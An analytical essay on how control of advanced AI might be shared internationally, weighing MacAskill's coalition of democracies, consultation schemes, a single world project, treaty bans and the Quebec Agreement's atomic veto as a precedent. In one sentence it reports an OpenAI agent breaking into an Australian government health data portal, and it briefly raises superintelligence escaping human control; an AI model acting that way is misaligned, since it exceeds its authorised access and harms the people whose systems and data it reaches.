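The philosopher William MacAskill has worked this idea out in the most detail, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He wants a coalition of democracies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. He calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He argues that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so it is safer to rely on the typical member of a coalition than on any one leader. He also argues that each member would insist on safeguards because it would fear the others.

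MacAskill's plan would have nine founding states. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, because he hopes that China will join later. Taiwan and China could both buy in as ordinary members.

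Members would need the project's approval to use more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model, about fifty times as many as GPT-4 is thought to have needed. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. MacAskill wants a lead so large that the project could pause for months at a dangerous moment without a rival overtaking it. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner.

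Countries that didn't join the project but stopped training frontier models would get cheap, restricted access to its AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would refuse any AI-related trade with countries that neither joined nor stopped training.

Votes would depend on equity. The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 23% would go on sale in stages to other countries and to companies, though companies couldn't vote. The last 10% would go to countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population.

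Most decisions would need a simple majority. A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include which values and loyalties to train into the model, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights.

### What the votes could stop

With 52% of the vote, the United States would have a simple majority on its own. MacAskill intends this because he thinks the US government would refuse anything less. Starting a training run isn't on his list of major decisions, so the president could presumably order one even if all eight other founders objected.

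It would be harder for him to retrain the model to put his own orders above the law, because he would need the support of at least five other founders. Even if the other four Five Eyes countries agreed, he would be one short, and Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could block him together. Any four founders could do the same, although four of the eight smaller founders would own only about 7.5% of the project if the eight split their 15% equally.

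The requirement for two-thirds of the votes is less reliable. If other countries bought the whole 23% and every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points, nearly everything the other founders own. But shares bought by companies carry no vote, which raises the American fraction of the remaining votes. If companies bought all 23%, only 77 points would carry votes, and the United States would have 52 of them, or about 67.5%. If unsold shares also carry no vote, it would have the same fraction on the first day, before anyone had bought anything.

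It is also unclear whether the 10% of equity set aside for countries in good standing carries votes. MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so countries that only receive some of this equity might not be able to vote with it.

| Who buys the 23% | Does the 10% carry votes? | US share of the votes | Extra points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52% | 14.7 |
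| Countries | No | 57.8% | 8 |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | None |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | None |

If companies bought everything on sale, only the founders' rule would keep the United States from making major decisions alone. MacAskill includes that rule in his main proposal but omits it from the draft treaty in his appendix, which requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. Amending the treaty counts as a major decision, so under the draft the United States could then rewrite the treaty alone. The omission is probably a mistake, and a drafter could fix it by restoring the founders' rule and capping the American share at 52% of the votes, whoever buys the rest.

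### Switches and split weights

A vote would give the allies only legal control, and half of the project's computers would be on American soil. If the president sent troops to the data centres, he could ignore the allies even if they outvoted him. MacAskill therefore adds two physical controls. The leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founding state would also hold one part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless six founding states agreed.

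No major decision could lawfully pass without the United States, since everyone else together has at most 48% of the votes. But six of the eight allies could use their physical keys to decrypt the weights without it, and the allies would host half of the data centres. The president's best defence would be his own shutdown switch. An American negotiator would surely notice this and demand that the United States be one of the six needed to decrypt the weights.

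The switches have the opposite problem, since New Zealand, with about five million people, could shut down a project that might cost a trillion dollars. MacAskill suspects that the United States wouldn't accept this. In a milder version, each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. The allies could punish the United States for seizing the project, but it would keep all the chips it owned.

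### What happened at Intelsat

MacAskill took much of his design from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. In 1964 the United States had the technology and the money to build the system alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States chose to share the system because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, especially in developing countries. It also needed foreign governments to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

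The first agreements based votes on expected use. The United States started with 60.1%, which new members could dilute to no less than 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so some Europeans had to agree. If a dispute over matters such as budgets or launches lasted more than 60 days, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

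The United States also ran the system day to day through COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose. The United States got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later. The allies gained a much stronger position within a decade, under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973. These capped the American share at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, with a transition until 1979.

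MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The allies might do worse in negotiating those terms than Intelsat's members did. In 1969 the United States still needed other countries for a global network, but once AGI exists, the United States may need allied engineers and money much less. It would then have little reason to give up its majority of the votes, so the allies would be wiser to settle the permanent terms before training starts.

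Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant United States will share votes over a valuable technology. It is much weaker evidence that a president would obey a foreign veto over something he regarded as a weapon, because Intelsat was mostly a commercial system and armed forces set up their own satellites. The wartime Quebec Agreement on the atomic bomb is a closer precedent for that.

### Consultation instead of votes

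Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar coalition of the US government, allied democracies and the leading AI and chip companies, but doubts that the US would let allies vote. The coalition would begin with one pilot model and grow if that went well. He concludes that each voting system he considers risks deadlock or leaving the United States outvoted. He thinks the US government would more likely make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others.

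Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs and received access according to how much they paid. He thinks consultation would still restrain the United States, because allies could withdraw if they strongly disliked a decision. A president would also struggle to secretly prepare a surprise attack if he had to win over several governments, so China might fear the project less.

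Threatening to leave gives allies the most leverage while the project needs the next batch of chips, and very little once the model is finished, particularly since Belfield expects the computers to be in the United States under American guard. Under MacAskill's proposal, allies would still have their switches and their parts of the weights at that point. An American president seems more likely to accept Belfield's partnership, but it provides much less protection against him.

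### Delay, spies and everyone left out

Both plans would make AI development more bureaucratic. Belfield concedes that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. A slow project could lose the lead that was supposed to let it pause safely. MacAskill's simple-majority rule reduces this danger by letting the United States decide routine matters alone, which is one reason to keep the list of major decisions short.

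More partners also mean more people who could steal the weights. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship, worked on the American atomic bomb and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. But several Americans also spied for the Soviets, so keeping foreigners out wouldn't have kept the bomb secret.

The founding countries would have less than a tenth of the world's population. India would receive roughly 1% of the equity but no board seat, because seats are reserved for countries that have supplied more than 1% of the investment. MacAskill calls the arrangement unjust to most of the world but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions.

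The most serious objection seems to be that a single project removes the competing developers who now check one another. If the president bullied five allies into agreeing with him, no independent company would have a comparable model to help it resist. Forethought's earlier work on coups advised against centralising AI for this reason, and concentration of power is among MacAskill's main worries. He has also become more hesitant about the whole idea since he first wrote about it, partly because he now thinks it more likely than he once did that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe.

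### What allies could offer or withhold

The allies' strongest leverage comes from the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and other essential suppliers are in Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill suggests that these countries could threaten to cut off the United States, or even to supply China instead. They could also offer the project priority access to chips. Allies could share the project's cost too, and foreign engineers might be happier to work on it if it wouldn't leave their own countries powerless.

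MacAskill admits that the threats he describes sound far-fetched today, but he expects governments to behave differently once they believe superintelligence is close and they could lose everything to whoever builds it first. The threats may not need to be very credible, because the allies would be asking for little and the United States would keep most of the control.

There are good reasons for doubt. Belfield, considering a rival project without the United States, points out that Japan and South Korea depend on American troops for their defence. Europe would struggle to lead such a project because its only frontier developer is France's Mistral, whose models lag behind the American ones, according to Fortune (2026). Taiwan, which has the most chips to withhold, wouldn't be a founder.

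The United States also claims authority over chips that other countries make. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Chip factories anywhere in the world now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the company that designed them isn't on an approved or authorised list. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS 2026) presented the rule as a way to stop rivals from renting American computing power through third countries. If an ally tried to use its factories as leverage, the United States would therefore have some leverage over those factories too.

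Allies also have influence as customers. The Trump administration wants other countries to buy American AI, and Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that cutting them off pushes them towards building their own. That risk might persuade a president to keep selling to allies, but it seems unlikely to persuade him to share a veto with them.

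### Access without a vote in 2026

No ally had a vote over an American frontier model in 2026, and even access depended on decisions by the US government and the companies. In the spring, Anthropic let Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, test Mythos. Apparently no EU government or company had access at the time, according to Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*. Three Japanese banks reportedly got access after the US treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, according to Semafor.

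Anthropic offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiation. The EU lost that access days later, when the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The restriction covered both people defending British hospitals and people working for Chinese intelligence.

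The leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, met in France the following week. They discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models, diplomats told Reuters, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that their joint statement promised closer coordination and asked officials to study the economic effects of AI, but that the scheme was still under discussion.

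When the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on 30 June, it kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). A week earlier, while Washington was still restricting their access to the models, the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals. They had thus agreed to cooperate on the supply chain that MacAskill wants allies to use as leverage. An official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that partners should help design controls on access instead of having them imposed.

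Britain had the best access of any ally and nearly lost it. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute could test them. Britain lobbied against this, and on 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute could again test models before release. Asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

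Some allied organisations can use the models for their own defence. NATO's communications agency has access to OpenAI's advanced cybersecurity models, and OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts its use at up to 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) a month. That eases the problem of exclusive access, but it gives NATO no say over what OpenAI builds or what the US government does with it.

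On 1 December the British institute announced that two OpenAI models had passed its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network that had taken five months to build. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed a little over five hours, without human help (RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026)). The institute could publish that warning because Washington had let it keep its access, but it had no power to make OpenAI hold the model back.

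## The case for an international body

MacAskill's coalition of democracies would leave out more than nine-tenths of humanity, but its decisions would affect everyone. If its superintelligence escaped human control, people in Lagos and Jakarta would be in as much danger as people in London. If the coalition kept control, it could probably dictate terms to every country outside it. American AI already causes some trouble abroad. Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australians had no say in how OpenAI ran that agent.

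Countries outside a coalition could also fight back. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. MacAskill and Hadshar fear that this prospect could drive excluded countries to steal the weights, take shortcuts on safety or attack the data centres. The coalition's promise to respect other countries' sovereignty would do little to reassure a Chinese leader, because nobody could enforce it once superintelligence existed. Supporters of an international body would give China a share of control instead.

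Such a body could inspect other people's AI projects, own the only project, or forbid the most dangerous work altogether.

### Inspectors

The usual model for inspection is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting civilian nuclear material into bombs. The agency's board can report violations to the UN Security Council, but it can't shut down a reactor. The IAEA reported North Korea in 1993, but the council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea first tested a bomb. Inspectors can also miss violations. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run part of a secret weapons programme at a site they had been visiting regularly.

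Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would check whether each government supervises its own developers properly. Countries that failed the check couldn't import advanced chips. He thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment, because many of the steps in making them can each be done by only one to three companies in the world. Each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

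Losing access to chips would frighten most countries, but not the United States, which designs the best ones. It may not frighten China for long either. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent says China is ordering few American chips while it builds up its own industry, though he believes it is many years behind.

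Inspectors would also need a way to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary computing. Belfield describes one idea, which is to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be in use for an undeclared run. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024) that no reliable method of checking compliance with an AI treaty existed yet. In 2025 he was still asking for work on verification technology alongside the treaties.

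### One project for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the boldest plan for joint ownership in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train a model with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. The best models of the day already exceeded this limit, and GPT-4 took about twenty times as many operations. Governments would require cloud companies to block larger training runs. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, would stay legal.

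MAGIC's scientists would work in a heavily guarded facility with no internet connection, perhaps in Singapore. They would first try to build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones, and would build more capable ones only if they succeeded. All member states would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines.

Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would agree to their proposal. They also say little about how the members would vote, which matters a great deal if MAGIC has the only superhuman model. *Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal, would have "world leaders and AI experts" decide when further development was safe, but it does not specify how many of them would have to agree.

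Supporters of joint laboratories often cite CERN, the European centre for particle physics, where each member state has one vote. CERN shows that countries can share the cost of a huge scientific project for decades. But it is a poor guide to sharing control of a dangerous project, because nobody could use a particle accelerator to seize power, and CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results.

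Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, preferred several laboratories to one. They would be independent non-profit organisations in different democracies. Governments would provide most of the money, and a multilateral organisation would set common rules. The laboratories would build AI that could defend humanity against rogue AI, and the rules would forbid using their AI for military or economic dominance. They would share their progress with one another but keep much of it from everyone else. If one country became a dictatorship, or one laboratory lost control of its AI, the others would have systems of comparable strength.

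Bengio has kept to the main idea. In 2024 he again suggested a network of laboratories under multilateral control. Hemmadi (2025) reported that in October 2025 he urged Canada to build and regulate AI with like-minded democracies. That December, in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, he argued that the world should manage the technology as a global public good. Like MacAskill's coalition, his network would include only democracies, but he would link it to the UN and to a body that sets safety standards for all countries.

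### A ban without a project

Miotti (2026), one of MAGIC's three authors, now emphasises an international treaty to prohibit superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Persuasion, Miotti argues that inspectors could enforce a ban because frontier AI needs rare chips and data centres that use as much power as small cities. Satellites can easily find those data centres.

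*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes such a treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and restricted dangerous research, and members would track AI chips to check on one another. The limits would last until development could continue safely. A milder treaty might license large runs one at a time, allowing each if the developer persuaded the body's experts.

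A ban has a political advantage over MAGIC, because rivals don't have to agree on who commands a shared superintelligence. But some country may break the ban. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the institute's treaty work, discusses sanctions and even destroying a violator's infrastructure. Both are much easier to imagine against a small country than against the United States or China.

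### The plan of 1946

Governments faced the same problem with the atomic bomb. In March 1946 the US State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped write. The report argued that inspection alone would fail. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owner intended. The report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Any such plant under national control would then be a violation, whatever its owner claimed.

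They also planned for a country seizing the plants on its soil. The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations, so everyone would notice a seizure and other countries would have comparable plants. The country that seized them would still need time to turn the material into bombs, and the others could respond in the meantime.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN. When Baruch addressed the UN's atomic energy commission on 14 June 1946, he added his own demand that violators face swift and certain punishment, and that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse: a treaty banning the bomb, the destruction of all existing bombs within three months, and no change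 to the veto.

At the end of December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union never accepted the plan, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb.

There were probably other obstacles besides the veto. Stalin was already trying to build a bomb, and he had little reason to let an authority with a pro-American majority own Soviet mines and send foreigners into Soviet factories. Acheson thought Baruch's demand made a Soviet refusal almost certain. He also thought it achieved nothing, because punishing a great power would mean war under any voting rules.

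### With a veto or without one

An AI body would face the dilemma that Baruch's demand exposed. The great powers won't join without a veto, but a veto would prevent the body from acting against the countries most likely to build superintelligence. This applies to the United States as much as to its rivals. It wanted the veto in the UN Charter in 1945, and it is hard to imagine today's Senate ratifying a treaty that let foreigners vote to switch off American data centres. Forethought expects a UN-led AGI project to be more legitimate than a coalition of democracies and more likely to include China, but it sees the risk of stalemate in the Security Council as a reason to prefer the coalition.

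The dilemma is worse for punishing violations than for approving training runs. Suppose a treaty bans large training runs unless a council that includes the United States and China agrees to them. Each country could veto the other's runs before they start, and both might sign the treaty for that reason. But if the United States trained the model anyway, it could also veto the penalty.

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan suggests a response to seizure that doesn't depend on a vote. If an international project had data centres in both countries, each could respond to a seizure by the other by taking over the data centres on its own soil. However, the countries would have much less warning than under the 1946 plan. A country that seized a uranium plant would still have had to make bombs, but it could start using a seized finished model the same day. The project would therefore have to prevent any one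 site from having access to the complete weights.

The United States and the Soviet Union enforced their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles without a judge. Each side's inspectors visited the other's bases, and either side could withdraw if it thought the other was cheating. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. An AI treaty could work the same way, but only if inspectors caught cheating early, since a country that gained superintelligence six months before its rivals might not care whether they withdrew.

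### What governments have agreed

Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their September 2026 summit in Washington to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Scott Bessent leads the talks with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry said the two had already held a first session and would hold the next by the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. No agreement between the two countries in 2026 gave either a veto over the other's AI.

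The incident channel is a form of notification. One consultant told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason to use the channel. He said each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, which Trump's Super Intelligence Force is still considering. The talks are closer to consultation. In November Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither country has to hold back a model that the other considers dangerous.

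After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump announced that the two would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That could prevent an accidental war, but it would not stop a coup, because the human involved could be the president giving the order.

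The UN has no veto over AI projects either. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the Security Council on 23 September, but a briefing doesn't commit anyone. The United States or China could block any binding council resolution on AI. China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China would give up little, since it could veto any Security Council resolution it opposed.

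### The danger of a world monopoly

Many people who fear an AI-enabled coup would fear a world body even more. How justified that fear is depends on what the body owns. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities but has no nuclear weapons, so it can't conquer anyone. Similarly, a body that only enforced an AI ban would have no superhuman model to misuse, although its officials could still harass a country they disliked or take bribes to overlook a secret data centre.

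MAGIC is much more worrying, because anyone who captured its facility would have the only model of its kind, and no other country would have anything comparable to resist with. Its supporters can reply that many governments would have to conspire. MacAskill and Hadshar give a simple calculation for democracies. If each leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic, and four of them would have to cooperate, the chance falls to 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%. This assumes that one leader's ambitions don't make another's more likely. It also leaves out the facility's director and guards, who might not need any government's help.

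A world body would also give votes to existing autocrats. MacAskill and Hadshar cite a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join a democratic coalition, 31% agreed. They add that replacing one ruler with a coalition that represents hundreds of millions of people multiplies the number represented by more than a hundred million, while expanding the coalition to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only about ten more. But the smaller coalition would still not represent a Nigerian whose interests differ from those of the people in it.

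Bengio's proposal for several laboratories guards against monopoly better than a single facility would, because if one were captured, the others would still have comparable AI. But spies would have more places to steal from, and more laboratories could lose control of a model. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a network of fewer than ten laboratories could replace the single facility they propose, though it would be somewhat less secure. If governments do build superhuman AI together, that added risk seems worth accepting. A body that inspects and forbids but builds nothing would avoid most of the danger, and the United States and China could join it without trusting each other to run a shared superintelligence.

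## Whether a written allied veto lasts, judged by the Quebec Agreement

An allied vote over American AI would rest on a legal agreement, at least until engineers can build something like MacAskill's split weights. The United States has given an ally a legal veto over its most powerful weapon once before. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, it promised not to use the atomic bomb without Britain's consent. Britain consented before the bombing of Hiroshima and gave up the veto in January 1948.

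### The bargain of August 1943

British physicists did much of the early work on the bomb, but Britain was under air attack and was a poor place to build the enormous plants needed to make one. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to concentrate the work in North America, and they signed the terms at Quebec on 19 August 1943. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) committed the two countries never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent". Both countries held this veto on paper, although only the United States was going to have a bomb. They also agreed that neither would tell a third country about the bomb unless both consented.

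Britain contributed its scientists and research. In return for a share in the project, Churchill gave up any claim to the commercial benefits of atomic energy beyond what the American president considered fair. Britain also put off building its own plants, which left it years behind when the war ended.

The agreement set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington with three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian. The Americans were Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The committee agreed on the programme of work, divided up scarce materials and settled disputes about what the agreement meant. But the governments kept control of the committee, so the power to refuse consent belonged to the British government. It could not physically enforce a refusal, because American forces would have the bombs, the aircraft and the airfield.

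### How London said yes

On 4 July 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson told the Combined Policy Committee that the British government concurred in using the bomb against Japan. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records that the committee "took note" that the two governments had agreed, then discussed what to tell Stalin.

*Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) reconstructs how London reached this decision. Wilson reported on 30 April that the Americans would soon need an answer. Sir John Anderson, the minister who ran the British atomic project, asked Churchill for his views on 2 May. Churchill took almost three weeks to reply, then another four to return Anderson's draft instructions with minor changes. He initialled the final version on 1 July. It covered any number of bombs, so the Americans didn't have to ask again before they bombed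 Nagasaki.

Churchill made the decision almost alone. He had refused to brief the full cabinet or the chiefs of staff on the project, and when Anderson asked him to tell more people, he wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin. Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister eleven days before Hiroshima, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

The three advisers who knew most about the bomb all had doubts about how the Americans would use it. One of them, Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to Stimson on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. In 1944 the same advisers had wanted Britain to press for international control of atomic energy before anyone used the bomb. They arranged for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr to put the case to Churchill, but Churchill kept interrupting him and talked to his own science adviser about other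 things.

Historians disagree about why Churchill consented so easily. Britain's official historians thought the government knew its opinion hardly counted in the Pacific war, and that it hoped to earn American cooperation afterwards by causing no trouble. Others think Churchill wanted a weapon to frighten the Soviet Union. Hymans argues that he hadn't grasped how much the bomb would change until 22 July, nearly three weeks after he had consented, when he read the full report of the first test.

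Hymans finds it hard to imagine that a British refusal could have stopped a determined United States. He thinks Britain had a better chance of influencing the decision in 1944, when American ideas were still vague. But Churchill could have attached conditions to his consent. On 18 July he suggested to President Truman that the Allies offer Japan easier surrender terms, but his best opportunity to ask for them had been two weeks earlier, when he gave his consent. Truman might well have refused, but the Americans evidently took the consent clause seriously enough to request consent two months ahead.

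A careless keyholder could be just as big a problem with AI. If an allied prime minister can cast the country's vote alone, he may approve a new model's deployment between meetings without understanding what the model can do. The ally could reduce this danger by requiring its leader to take advice from a cabinet committee that has its own experts.

### How Britain lost the veto

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war until both countries ended it. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* describes how this collaboration broke down. Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister promised "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945. When Britain asked for help with plutonium plants, Truman replied that he had never understood the promise to cover plant design. American officials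 also pointed out that they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, and they feared that doing so would disturb the talks there on international control of atomic energy.

Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which cut off most exchange of atomic information with foreign countries, including Britain. Congress didn't learn the terms of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). The act didn't cancel the British veto, which lasted another 17 months.

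Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, the Republican senators who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, were especially disturbed when they learned of the clause. In November 1947 they met Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, and James Forrestal, the defence secretary. Forrestal wrote in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Lovett explained the clause partly by Britain's fear of reprisals if the United States used the bomb in a European war. Lovett nevertheless wanted to scrap it.

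He also wanted Britain's uranium. Since July 1946 the two countries had divided new ore equally, and Britain had built up a stockpile of about 3,200 tons that it couldn't yet use, while the American bomb programme was running short. Vandenberg approved of Lovett's aims, but warned that if Lovett didn't achieve them, he would propose conditions on aid to Britain under the Marshall Plan, which Britain badly needed and Congress was about to debate.

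Britain knew that the atomic talks were connected to the debate on aid. Lovett (1947) asked George Marshall, in the December 1947 telegram *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*, to explain to the British foreign secretary that the talks were urgent because they had to finish before the subject came up in that debate. At the opening session on 10 December, Lovett said that the governments should get the wartime agreements "out of the way", except for any parts still useful. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) include a British question about what would happen to those agreements, but no British objection.

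The British delegates had arrived with instructions not to ship any of their uranium. Halfway through the talks they went home to consult and came back ready to agree. On 7 January 1948 the three governments adopted a modus vivendi, or interim arrangement, that cancelled the consent clause. The United States got all the output of the Belgian Congo's mines for two years and access to most of the British stockpile. Britain got an exchange of information in nine technical areas. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, a draft of his report to the Joint Committee, Lovett (1948) says the United States stood "to learn more than we give" from this exchange.

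Lovett credited his success to a frank explanation of what the American bomb programme needed. The Marshall Plan was probably at least as persuasive.

### Truman gives his word

Britain tried to recover some influence in December 1950. Chinese troops were driving back the American-led forces in Korea, and Truman's answers at a press conference had suggested that he was considering using the atomic bomb. Attlee flew to Washington. After a private talk with him on 7 December, Truman told the assembled officials that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing. *Memorandum for the Record* (Jessup and Arneson, 1950) reports that Truman refused, saying that writing down a dishonest man's promise would not improve it, and that Attlee thanked him.

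Truman's officials began to undo the promise the next day. Before the talks, they had advised him to make no commitment that restricted American action. Lovett, by then at the Defense Department, reminded him how strongly the senators had objected to the old veto. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's atomic adviser, then drafted two sentences for the public communiqué, and the British accepted them. In them, Truman stated his hope that world conditions would never call for the bomb and his wish to keep the prime minister informed of developments that might change the situation.

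The British had recorded the original promise in their minutes. American officials told them to delete it, saying the president had since "corrected" it. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their files.

| Date | What the United States promised | Form of sharing | Written down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1943 | Not to use the bomb without British consent | Veto | Yes, in secret |
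| January 1948 | Nothing about use | None | Yes, in secret |
| 7 December 1950 | Not to consider using it without consulting Britain | Consultation | Only in each side's private notes |
| 8 December 1950 | A wish to keep the prime minister informed | Notification | Yes, in public |

Truman never used the bomb in Korea, so nobody knows whether he would have kept his promise to consult Attlee first. The promise wouldn't have bound Dwight Eisenhower, who took office two years later, but writing it down would at least have given the British a record of it to show him.

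### Whether publicity would have saved it

Few people could defend the British veto because few knew it existed. In March 1951, three years after the veto was cancelled, the MP Raymond Blackburn asked in the House of Commons whether Britain still had a right to be consulted about the bomb. Hansard (1951), the record of parliamentary debates, reports a minister's reply that no formal agreement now regulated atomic cooperation and that Washington wouldn't allow Britain to publish the wartime one. Churchill, by then leader of the opposition, accepted that Britain couldn't publish it alone.

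Parliament was interested in atomic energy. *Dissenting Visions* (Roitto, 2015) counts 150 references to it in Parliament in 1945 and 1946. But members had never seen the terms of the right, so they could hardly protest its loss. The Soviet Union may have known more than they did, because one of the two officials who signed the minutes of the December 1947 meeting was Donald Maclean, a British diplomat and Soviet spy.

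Even the Americans who wanted to cancel the clause were vague about its terms. Forrestal's note wrongly attributes a veto to Canada as well, and Lovett's draft report describes the clause as a duty to "consult".

Secrecy also meant that neither legislature had approved the agreement. Churchill told the Commons in April 1954 that it was too secret to reveal to Parliament, so ratification never arose in either country (Hansard 1954). In January 1952 he had shown the text to Senator Brien McMahon, the chief author of the 1946 act, who reportedly said that Congress would not have passed the act if it had known about the agreement (Hansard 1954). McMahon may only have been polite to a visiting prime minister. When Vandenberg and Hickenlooper learned about the veto, they wanted to abolish it.

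Publicity would have made the veto harder to cancel but also harder to obtain. Roosevelt couldn't have asked the Senate to ratify the agreement in 1943 without revealing the bomb project, and the Senate might have refused. An AI agreement wouldn't have the secrecy problem, because everyone already knows that frontier AI exists. Allies could ask Congress to write their veto into a statute, and a president couldn't then cancel it through the minutes of a committee.

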